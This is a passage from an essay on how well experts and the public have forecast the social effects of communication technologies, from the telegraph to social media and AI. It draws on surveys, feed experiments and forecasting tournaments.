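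Dylan Tweney, an editor at *Wired*, thought that by 2020 customers would know more about companies than the companies themselves did. Instead, companies learned far more about their customers than customers learned about them, as Tydeman and colleagues had expected in 1982 when they wrote about households' data flowing out of the home.

CircleID's *Survey Says Internet Won't Make Us Stupid* reports that 80 percent of the same respondents expected the popular gadgets and applications of 2020 to come "out of the blue". Yet 76 percent agreed that the internet would have made people more intelligent by 2020 and that they would make better choices. The respondents were more willing to predict how the internet would affect people's judgement than which products would become popular.

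### Democracy by 2030

Experts surveyed in the summer of 2019 were less optimistic. Pew Research Center's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020) reports that 49 percent of 979 respondents expected technology to weaken core aspects of democracy by 2030, 33 percent expected it to strengthen them, and 18 percent expected no significant change. The 2010 survey had a different question and different respondents, so comparing the two results can't show whether experts changed their minds. Both groups may have been extrapolating from recent events. The 2010 respondents answered soon after a presidential campaign that had used the internet to recruit volunteers, and the 2019 respondents answered after years of news about disinformation.

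At least one person kept his forecast when the mood changed. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, wrote in 2010 that by 2020 people would be well into replacing industrial-age institutions and would be governing and educating themselves. In the later survey he wrote that the internet was "gradually" moving society towards participatory democracy. He may yet be right, but his later forecast had no deadline, so it can't be checked against a date.

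The question about 2030 will be hard to grade even then. It doesn't specify which country's democracy respondents should consider. If American elections or courts are in worse condition by 2030, graders will still have to work out how much technology contributed.

### Why polarisation is hard to grade

The 2004 statement on politics predicted that by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that filtered out challenging views, that this would further polarise political debate, and that meaningful consensus would become difficult or impossible. Cass Sunstein had given a similar warning, and several respondents named him. Thirty-two percent agreed with the statement, 37 percent disagreed and 13 percent challenged it. Respondents answered in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign, which makes the low agreement more surprising.

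Americans did become more hostile to the other party. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, which compares surveys from twelve rich countries, found that the average American partisan rated their own party about 27 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale in 1978, and about 56 points higher in 2020. This increase alone does not show that half the experts were wrong.

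But the statement was about a cause, and in the same comparison hostility rose more slowly in five of the other countries and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden, although the internet spread in all of them. In an earlier paper, the same economists found that polarisation among Americans had grown most in the age groups least likely to use the internet. These findings are evidence against the internet being the main cause. It may still have contributed indirectly, if older people watched television programmes that had become more partisan to compete with it.

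Experiments can isolate a cause, and researchers working with Meta ran several large ones around the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

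Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the filtering claim more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. About half of what the typical user saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and only about 15 percent came from the other side. The researchers cut the like-minded material by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including hostility to the other party and extremity of views.

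These results are strong evidence about the effects of changing adults' feeds for three months during an election, but weaker evidence about the effects of social media over a decade. Most of the participants had used the platforms for years, so any polarising effect may already have happened. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta's emergency election measures had also reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, which made the comparison group's feed milder than usual. If social media change how politicians and television presenters talk, people in both groups hear the result, so comparing the groups can't detect it.

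Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change is small, but Americans' feelings towards the other party had taken roughly three years to change by that much. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or grow.

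Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned about 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who moved off it did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was switched off. This may explain why the 2020 experiments, which took things away from people, found so little. But the X experiment found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

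Some parts of the 2004 statement were more accurate than others. Polarisation increased, and many people see mostly like-minded material, though the typical Facebook user sees little political content. The evidence that the filtering caused the polarisation is weak. "Meaningful consensus" has no agreed measure, and Hapgood asked whether there had been any in the nineteenth century, when Americans fought a civil war.

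The people who rejected the statement were therefore partly right, and some of their reasons still look sound. In Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State wrote that polarisation came from a failure to find common ground when values differ, and that the internet would "abet this tendency". Henry Jenkins of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that people would still encounter other points of view because they also go online to talk about hobbies and culture. Others were too hopeful, including one who expected the level of political debate to rise as more people went online.

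Two anonymous respondents made better predictions than the survey statement. One doubted that most people would choose their own filters and expected filtering to be "surreptitious and insidious", two years before Facebook introduced its News Feed. The other suspected that exposure to opposing views, as exaggerated by the media, polarised people. Bail and colleagues found some support for this in 2018, when they paid Twitter users to follow an account that repeated messages from the other side. After a month, the Republicans had become more conservative, while the Democrats had hardly changed. If that respondent was right, Sunstein's proposed remedy of more contact with the other side could increase polarisation, depending on what people encounter.

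### Hits on products and hits on norms

Of the 14 statements from 2004, six were about products or channels, seven were about effects on society, and one, about an attack, belongs to neither group. If the more common of "agree" and "disagree" counts as the respondents' forecast, they were right about creative work and about online voting, which they expected not to happen. They were half right about two of the other statements on products or channels and wrong about two. On effects on society, they were right about surveillance, half right about trust, and wrong about civic involvement and health care. Nobody can confidently grade the other three.

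With half marks for half-right answers, the forecasts score three out of six on products and channels and one and a half out of four on effects. This fits the usual verdict, but the difference means almost nothing. If a lenient grader marked the health care forecast half right, because access to care did improve, the two scores would be equal. The civic result is also fragile, since 42 percent agreed with the statement and another 42 percent disagreed with it or challenged it. The clearer difference is that three of the seven effect statements could not be graded, while all six product and channel statements could.

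The forecast about surveillance was the only one about effects that clearly succeeded, but it was also nearly certain to come true. One respondent pointed out that the number of arrests would probably grow with the population anyway. Crawford's forecast was more informative. She predicted that private firms would do most of the surveillance, in order to sell things, and would not give their data to the government. She was right about the selling, but in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from the largest internet companies.

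Hardly any of the statements were about norms. The one about work and leisure comes closest, but it was too vague to grade. None covered whether people would think it rude to look at a phone during dinner, whether an employer might fairly read an applicant's posts, or whether strangers would mind being filmed, although all of these were familiar arguments by 2014. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether experts can forecast norms.

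Respondents did raise one norm themselves, in their comments on file-sharing. Stanley Chodorow, a historian, expected people to begin obeying copyright rules as they came to see the internet as part of society. Ted Eytan, a doctor, expected a new generation to grow up with a norm against sharing. Another respondent thought the young would share everything "without hesitation or conscience". Illegal copying fell mostly because cheap, legal streaming made it less worth the trouble, and there is little sign that people came to think it more wrong. An anonymous respondent came closest, predicting that file-sharing networks would survive but be hard to use, and that most people wouldn't bother.

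## Experiments and tournaments on forecasting social change

Respondents to the 2004 survey voted on statements that often made several claims, and hardly any concerned a norm. A forecasting tournament is a fairer test because the organisers choose the measures in advance, ask for a number or a probability for a stated date, and score everyone with the same formula. Vague wording therefore can't explain poor results.

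### Social scientists against simple arithmetic

In the spring of 2020, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues invited behavioural and social scientists to forecast twelve monthly measures of American society. The measures included the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval ratings, support for each party, life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling on Twitter, prejudice against Black and Asian Americans, and the stereotype that careers are for men. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the results of two rounds. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the year from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast the six months from November.

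The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple methods. One used the average of past months, another started from recent values and added changes drawn at random from the past, and the third extended a straight line. In the first round, 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the same data. To compare measures on different scales, the organisers divided each team's average error by the typical month-to-month change in the past data. Lower scores were better, and a team that missed by an average of five points on a measure that usually moved by two points a month would score 2.5.

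The table shows on how many of the twelve measures the scientists were clearly more accurate.

| Compared with | First round (12 months) | Second round (6 months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three simple methods | 1 | 5 |
| The average of the three methods | 3 | 7 |
| 802 members of the public | 4 | Not compared |

Beating all three methods is a harsh standard, because nobody knew beforehand which would do best. But in the first round, the scientists beat even the average of the three on only a quarter of the measures. A straight-line forecast did better than the five best teams on each measure about half the time. In the second round, its error on polarisation, which many of the scientists had theories about, was roughly half of theirs.

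The teams tended to assume that society would stay much as it had recently been. On many measures they predicted too little change, and they did worse on the first six months of the pandemic than on the next six, when several measures moved back towards their old levels. Newer data improved the forecasts more than a shorter horizon did. Among teams that entered both rounds, the average error score for the same six months fell from 2.54 for forecasts made in May to 1.99 for forecasts made in the autumn. But teams that revised an old forecast did no better than teams that were new in the second round.

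About four in ten forecasts relied only on theory or intuition, and these were no more accurate than the public's. Forecasts that used past data were somewhat more accurate. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams did slightly better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before, but a team's confidence did not predict its accuracy.

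The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast, and the results might have been better otherwise. Poor measurement doesn't seem to explain the errors. Party support was among the hardest subjects to forecast, though the data came from good national polls, while gender stereotypes were among the easiest, though the data came from volunteers on a website. But the tournament could only cover subjects with years of monthly figures, and none of the twelve was a norm in the strict sense. A measure of prejudice records what people feel or associate, not what they think others should say or do. The scientists also forecast existing trends, not how a new technology would affect them.

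### Getting the direction right

Predicting only whether something will rise or fall should be easier than predicting a monthly figure. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions by asking 717 psychological scientists from many countries and 394 members of the American public how trust in other people, polarisation, traditionalism, loneliness and other things would change in the United States. They asked in April and May 2020 and checked the answers six months and a year later. On average, the scientists did no better than chance or the public. People who said they had expertise in a subject were no more accurate on it, much as Wise had found with technical experts.

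Six months later, the researchers asked 270 scientists and 411 members of the public how the same things had changed since April. The scientists again did no better than chance. So uncertainty about the future was only part of the difficulty, since people could not tell the direction of changes they had just lived through. A forecaster who doesn't know whether trust is currently rising has little to extrapolate from, and he won't learn much from his old forecasts if he judges them by his own impression of events.

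Reliable figures existed for only ten of the fifteen subjects in the longer version of the survey, so the result may not apply to all social change. But it is relevant to what psychologists tell reporters. In the news of that spring, the team found 719 judgements about the pandemic's effects by 213 psychological scientists. Most of the judgements were based on intuition, and more than a quarter were outside the speaker's own field. Grossmann told Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change*, that the scientists were at least less sure of their forecasts than the public was.

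### Predicting one's own values

People seem to underestimate how much their own values will change, even though they know a great deal about themselves. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate how important ten values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to in ten years. At every age, people expected their values to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the past ten. The gap was smaller among older people but still present after 50.

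The researchers found the same pattern in personality and in preferences such as favourite music, and thought it could be costly. In one experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay an average of $80 to see a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed the same people over time, so those who looked back might have exaggerated how much they had changed. They had checked this for personality against a survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The match between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own study, the match between present and remembered personality was 0.51, and between present and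 predicted personality it was 0.65. This suggests that people remembered roughly how much they had changed but underestimated how much they would change, although the two studies used different questionnaires and there was no such check for values. The concert experiment is weaker evidence still, because people know if their old favourite band went on to make bad records, but they can't know this about their current one.

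The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had a different objection, which Berreby described on the website Big Think. A man who thinks each of five preferences has a 40 percent chance of changing should answer "the same" to all five questions, since that is the likelier answer each time. Yet he expects two of them to change, and is 92 percent sure that at least one will. His answers would look like evidence of the illusion even though he had made no mistake. In another version, 1,163 people said how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. This question avoids most of the problem, and people still expected less change than others remembered.

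*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 students for the four months around their graduation. The students predicted less change than they later remembered, as in the earlier research, but this gap was small. Both their predictions and their memories underestimated the measured change by much more. Some of that measured change was probably noise, because people give slightly different answers to the same questions from one week to the next.

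Participants' main mistake was failing to expect decline. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by 12 on average. Students whose scores rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained 13. So people did expect to change, mostly for the better.

The effect also varies between cultures. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, found it among British students but not among Chinese students in Macau. On a scale of values, the British students remembered a change of 1.61 over the past ten years and expected 1.09 over the next ten, while the Chinese students remembered 1.18 and expected 1.10. The students were about 20, so they were comparing themselves with children of ten, and it would be odd for them to expect as much change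 by 30. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* makes a similar point about adults under 40, who expected their openness to stay the same, as research on personality suggests it largely does.

People probably underestimate how much their own values will change, but by less than the first study implied. None of these experiments asked people to forecast other people's values, which is a different task because a society's values also change as younger generations replace older ones, even if nobody changes their mind.

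### Forecasts about democratic institutions

Tournaments have had more success with single events. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as a naval clash in the South China Sea. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, one group found several strategies that made volunteers more accurate. Forecasters can also answer yes-or-no questions about whether an election loser will concede or a president will pardon his allies. Political scientists have answered many such questions for Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy.

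In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little scored political scientists' forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for democracy, with an average of 254 forecasts per event. The average forecast was 45 percent, but 22 percent of the events happened. When an expert gave an event a probability above 90 percent, it happened 61 percent of the time. Specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than other political scientists. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings did barely better than chance.

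Little scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. Individual experts scored 0.20. Always saying 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and always saying 22 percent would have scored about 0.17, although nobody knew in advance to choose 22 percent. The experts' median forecast also scored 0.17, and correcting it for their pessimism lowered the score to 0.10.

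The last improvement may be partly an artefact, because Little seems to have derived the correction from the same events he tested it on. But the experts could clearly tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50 percent happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75 percent did. Although the experts ranked threats to institutions well, they misjudged how probable each one was, which is much easier to correct than not knowing which threats to worry about.

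People can also check the corrected forecasts against events. In November 2024 the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on the chamber's procedures, would lose the job by the end of June 2025. Little's correction cut this to 14 percent, and the parliamentarian was still in office then. A correction learned under one president may not work under the next.

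These forecasts cover at most a few years, whereas telephone companies took about forty years to accept sociable calls. *Long range subjective probability* describes a rare exception, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would become nuclear powers. Researchers could not check all the answers until 2022. They chose subjects that change slowly and rarely to give the forecasters a "sporting chance".

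### People and AI systems in 2026

A tournament now under way compares people with AI systems on such questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, set up an index of threats to American democracy that averages the probabilities forecast for 39 questions, asked for 2025–26 and again for 2027–28. The announcement, *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, offers $7,500 in prizes to the most accurate forecasters and another $2,500 that depends on snapshots timed to match Bright Line Watch's surveys. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* objects that whoever chooses the questions can bias the index. Bright Line Watch chose them, and the index would look different if it included more things that might go well.

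By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events the index was tracking had happened, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). That month, 568 political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100, up from 57 in the previous survey. Human forecasters on Metaculus predicted that the rating would fall to 51 by the end of the year, while AI forecasters from the companies Mantic and FutureSearch both predicted 56. The AI forecasters also gave a higher probability than the human forecasters did that two or more losers of competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in November. No law requires candidates to concede, so this question tests whether people or AI systems are better at predicting when politicians will break a norm.

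Whether the public accepts the breaking of a norm is a separate question, and it can also be measured. American states normally redraw their electoral districts every ten years, but several began redrawing them ahead of schedule in 2025 and 2026 to help one party. Public approval of this fell from 30 to 20 percent between September 2025 and July 2026, though a forecaster might have expected people to get used to it. Approval among Republicans, whose party had started the early redrawing in Texas, fell from 52 to 34 percent.

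AI systems can estimate some existing norms. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, gave four language models facts about 125 countries and asked what people there believed about their compatriots' willingness to pay towards fighting climate change. The estimates differed from Gallup's polls by about five percentage points on average, and were about as accurate as those of ordinary statistical models. The language models did worse in poorer countries with less internet access. Estimates of what people believe about their compatriots are useful for forecasting norms, because people often follow what they believe others expect. But the polls were from 2021 and 2022, so the models were estimating the recent past.

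### Trying out a technology before it exists

Experimenters can also study how people would behave with a technology that isn't available yet. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes experiments that simulate a future technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure what they do. The aim is to escape a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. Society can shape a technology most easily when it is new, but that is when people know least about its effects.

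Their main example is their own work on driverless cars. In surveys published in 2016, 76 percent of participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But their typical likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 out of 100 if the law required cars to work that way, compared with 59 if it didn't. The researchers then launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world.

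The surveys found a conflict between what people want from others and what they want for themselves, which could matter to any government writing such a law. But respondents were only imagining a purchase, and the technology has also arrived in a different form. By 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, and a passenger who hails one for ten minutes isn't choosing a car for the family. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, recalling surveys from about twenty years ago that asked how people felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, which is not what nanotechnology turned out to be used for.

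To make simulations more realistic than written descriptions, some researchers have put people in virtual reality, and others have had a hidden person operate a robot "boss" to see whether people would obey it. Experiments on cooperation between people and software agents found evidence of a norm before most people had encountered such agents. People were less willing to cooperate with a cooperative machine than with another person, partly because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

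The method suits only some technologies. Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to study those that already have at least a small prototype, would bring moderate changes, and have effects that appear quickly. An experiment could test whether people approve of parents choosing an embryo's traits, but not how the stigma around rejected traits would change over the years. By their guidelines, text messaging and 24-hour news channels would have been good subjects, but not electricity or the internet. For AI, they suggest studying narrow uses, such as software that detects lies.

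One paper opens with a scenario in which scientists simulated social media in advance and learned what it would do to mental health and democracy. In the experiments with Meta, changing real users' feeds for three months had no measurable effect on hostility between the parties, so it is doubtful that a simulation would have revealed these effects. A one-hour session with a mock website would probably have shown no effect either, or one that lasted only for the hour.

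Laboratory experiments also leave out the people who run institutions. An experiment with an AI lie detector might show that people become more willing to accuse each other, as Rahwan and colleagues suggest, but it can't show whether judges would admit the results as evidence or whether employers would make everyone take the test. A similar experiment with stockbrokers and telephones in 1890 might have shown that brokers would trade as happily from Boston as from New York, but it would not have included the managers of the New York Stock Exchange, who banned telephones from the trading floor.

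## Explanations for the misses, tested against the record

Forecasters who wrote books, speeches and government reports could have considered people such as the managers of the New York Stock Exchange, whom an experimenter in 1890 could not have brought into a laboratory, but most didn't. Scholars have offered many reasons for this omission, and each sounds convincing next to a well-chosen example. A stricter test is whether the reason also applies to people who forecast social effects well, such as Herbert Simon on attention or Stewart Baker on what people would willingly reveal.

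### Too little social change, or too much

In *Imagining Tomorrow* (1986), Joseph Corn, a historian at Stanford University, collected ten essays on the futures that Americans used to expect. He saw three recurring mistakes. Some forecasters put new machines into a society that otherwise stayed the same. Others expected one invention to change everything, as in early predictions about X-rays, nuclear power and electric light. In *The history of 'futurism,' and the future of space*, the Christian Science Monitor's reviewer described these predictions as visions of "painless, total revolution". Others expected a machine to solve a social problem. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Why Our "Amazing" Science Fiction Future Fizzled*, Corn gave the example of the car, which did get rid of the manure, but which people around 1900 had hoped would rid cities of both filthy streets and traffic jams.

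Corn thought Americans expected so much of machines because they had never accepted radical political change and preferred technology. That can't be the whole reason, because Britons had similar hopes. The anonymous writer of 1857 set aside the "moral effects" of a telegraph to India, which implies that people in Britain had been promising them.

The record has examples of all three mistakes. Annie Randall White assumed that the etiquette of dinner invitations would survive the telephone. John Carty expected the telephone to end war. According to Time's *The Futurists*, the inventor and designer Buckminster Fuller believed in the 1960s that politics would fade away amid general plenty. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal extraction to all technical progress, and then to thought itself, and expected the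 curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Coal output had been doubling about every ten years. At that rate it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

Corn's list covers opposite errors, so it can account for almost any wrong forecast after the event. On this account, a forecaster who expected too little change assumed society would stay fixed, and one who expected too much believed in total revolution. To be useful, the list would have to help us predict who will make which mistake.

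One possible explanation is that people expect what they know well to stay the same and expect revolutions elsewhere. Telephone managers took their own authority for granted. Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport, who taught at universities, were cautious in predicting radio's effect on education but rash in predicting its effect on fascism. But the experts surveyed in 2004 don't fit this explanation, since many of them worked at universities and still expected the internet to transform education.

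The time horizon of a forecast may matter more than familiarity. In the tournament on monthly social measures, the scientists forecast too little change over a year, while the boldest predictions of total revolution, such as Carty's and Fuller's, had no firm date. The same forecaster can underestimate change over the next year and overestimate it in the long run.

Some recent writing about AI also assumes that society won't adapt. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two scenarios in which AI gradually takes over economic and political decisions. He objects that they extend current trends and assume present attitudes will persist. In both, feedback loops only make matters worse and nobody organises serious resistance. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, although it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

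### From the device to the effect

Another explanation attributes the misses more to what was being forecast than to the forecasters. No one could infer from a telegraph line how reporters ought to write. Norms and institutions change only when many people use a technology and companies, rivals and governments respond to that use and to each other. William Ogburn had made this point about cars. Jedlička, borrowing an image from Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, writes that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

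Suppose a forecaster in 1845 had worked out how the telegraph might lead to neutral news reporting, by the route James Carey later described. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telegraph lines join most large American cities by 1865 | 80% | 80% |
| Newspapers regularly pay for news sent by wire | 80% | 64% |
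| A few agencies supply most of it | 50% | 32% |
| The agencies sell to papers of opposing parties, so they leave out opinion | 60% | 19% |
| Reporters come to think of leaving out opinion as a duty | 40% | 8% |

Each step is plausible, but a forecaster who is 80 percent sure of the device should give the norm only an 8 percent chance. If he is ten points too confident at every step, he will give it 17 percent, more than twice what he should.

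The 8 percent is the chance that neutrality arrives by this route. It could also arrive by another, for example because advertisers want readers of both parties. If that has a 15 percent chance of happening when the first route fails, the total rises to about 22 percent. Carty's forecast of a common tongue came partly true by another route. Forecasts that rely on long causal chains are therefore wrong about causes more often than about outcomes.

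This explanation fits much of the record. It accounts for Wise's finding that predictions of effects were less accurate than predictions of technical changes. It also accounts for the pattern in the 1982 videotex study, in which Tydeman and colleagues did well when only one or two steps separated cheap information from a result, as with data flowing out of the home. They did badly on the two-party system, where the result also depended on electoral law and on what the parties did to survive.

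Long chains of steps should have made forecasters cautious, since the probabilities of the steps have to be multiplied together. They may have been so confident partly because extra steps make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the invasion and the break together can't be likelier than the break alone.

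Sociable telephone calls are a clear counterexample. The causal chain had only one step, because people liked to talk and the telephone let them, but the telephone industry still missed this use.

### Sellers, critics and promises

Many of the forecasters had a stake in the success of the technology they wrote about. Carty worked for the company that would build the world telephone, Hubbard was trying to sell Bell's patents, and most of the people in Book and Frontani's archive had a stake in the internet. In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of social action, the American sociologist Robert Merton wrote that someone who badly wants the intended result of an action may not consider any others.

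According to Barkett (2026), the central claim of the sociology of expectations is that promising a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promise more likely to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* applies this idea to two essays of late 2024, by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both essays present the arrival of human-level AI as a matter of course and place their writers' companies at the centre of it without identifying them as businesses. Barkett concedes that an economist could read the essays as ordinary signals to investors and regulators, but he thinks this reading is incomplete because such essays also help to establish their writers as people entitled to speak for everyone's future.

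The idea may explain the gap between forecasts of devices and forecasts of effects better than it explains any single forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip-makers eventually published joint roadmaps to keep to that schedule, so thousands of engineers were working to make a forecast about devices come true. No industry draws up a similar roadmap for manners. This would help explain why Albright's judges gave high marks to forecasts of computers and communication.

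But promises fail when customers don't want the product. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder spent about $50 million on a videotex service called Viewtron and closed it in 1986. Canada's government promoted Telidon, but the public did not want that either.

Having a stake in a technology is also a poor guide to who will be wrong about it. Herman Hettinger admired commercial broadcasting and praised its advertisers, yet he was closer to the truth about radio propaganda than Cantril and Allport, who had no commercial stake. Telephone companies stood to profit from foreseeing sociable calls, but they discouraged them. Lauren Weinstein was working on teletext when he predicted that households would not pay for it.

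Critics have interests and temperaments too. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen suspects some who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would keep out their competitors, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put his own fears down partly to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on views of history than on technical knowledge. If so, a forecaster's stake is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't show which way he has erred.

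Professional technology assessors can add to the problem. The philosopher Nicole Karafyllis examined "vision assessment", which studies the futures that scientists and the media imagine for a field such as nanotechnology. She objected that it tests whether the public will accept a technology before anyone has judged whether the technology is acceptable or whether it works. She argued that ethicists lend weight to a mere vision by evaluating it, and that they should sometimes refuse.

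### Forecasts that nobody scores

People improve at a task when they find out how they did. Forecasters of social effects rarely find out, because they word their forecasts vaguely and nobody goes back to check. The defence analyst Fred Iklé raised this difficulty in "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", an essay in the 1967 *Daedalus* issue *Toward the Year 2000*. The same issue carried an essay by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Albright's judges did not assess Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations until 2002.

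Some good evidence supports this argument. Volunteers in the US intelligence tournament became more accurate after answering hundreds of questions and learning the results. By contrast, the experts of 2004 repeated a forecast about schools that had already failed once. Nobody had scored the earlier forecast in a way that had consequences for them.

Scoring has two limits, however. Many changes in norms take a generation, so a forecaster may be able to learn from only one outcome in a career. Scoring also favours whatever is easy to score. Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding observe in *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality* (2010) that assessments concentrate on "hard" impacts that can be put into numbers, such as those on health and safety, and pay much less attention to "soft" ones, such as changes in roles, responsibilities and moral norms. The 2004 survey and the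 tournament on social change likewise included few or no questions about norms.

Forecasters could get around part of this by scoring the early steps in the chain of effects they predict. Someone in 1845 could not have waited for reporters to develop a professional conscience, but within ten years he could have checked whether newspapers were buying wire news and whether one agency was selling to papers of both parties. As long as he had written the chain down, these checks would have shown him early whether his reasoning was on course.

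The telephone companies are evidence against the idea that feedback is enough to correct forecasters. They had better data than almost any other forecaster, but they dismissed the behavior it showed as misuse.

### Forecasts that change events

Merton also argued in his 1936 essay that a public forecast becomes a new fact in the situation it describes, and that people may act on it. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly in response, and their unions slowed the process Marx had foreseen. Twelve years later Merton described the reverse case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when depositors who wrongly believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

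If forecasts often failed because people acted on them, some of the worst-looking forecasts would be the most useful. *What we got wrong*, a European Union Institute for Security Studies review of forecasts that didn't come true, lists a change in policy among six causes of failure and calls it perhaps the best way to be wrong. Jedlička expects reactions to AI forecasts to matter as much as AI itself. He coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval that people bring about because they expect a technical one. Fisher and Severini describe a self-fulfilling version, in which companies hurry to build advanced AI because they believe the first to do so will win everything.

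Hardly anyone acted on the forecasts of communication technology, so few of them can have been wrong because people responded to them. Carty predicted a world without war, and the wars that followed were not a response to his prediction. The best candidate for a forecast that people acted on is the 1982 study's warning about household data, but it was only one of several warnings before Congress acted.

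The excuse that a warning prevented the disaster is also easy to abuse, because any forecaster can use it when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. Comparing places that prepared to different degrees can sometimes settle whether it is true. Companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion to stop computers from failing when the date changed to 2000, and few computers failed. But few failed in countries such as Italy, where people had prepared much less. The warnings probably prevented some failures, but they were too strong.

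### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that better forecasting would not solve the problem. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, other industries, habits and jobs have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, so that mistakes do less harm.

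American radio fits the second half of the dilemma. By the early 1930s many educators disliked what advertising had done to broadcasting, but in 1934 the Senate voted 42 to 23 against reserving a quarter of radio channels for non-profit stations. By then the industry opposing the proposal had national networks and millions of listeners.

The first half fits less well. In February 1922, before the first radio advertisement aired, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said it was inconceivable that Americans would let radio be "drowned in advertising chatter". He saw the danger in time but lacked a way of paying for programmes that Congress and the industry would accept. Britain faced the same uncertainty that year and chose a licence fee and a single broadcaster. So ignorance was not the main obstacle in the case where early control would have mattered most.

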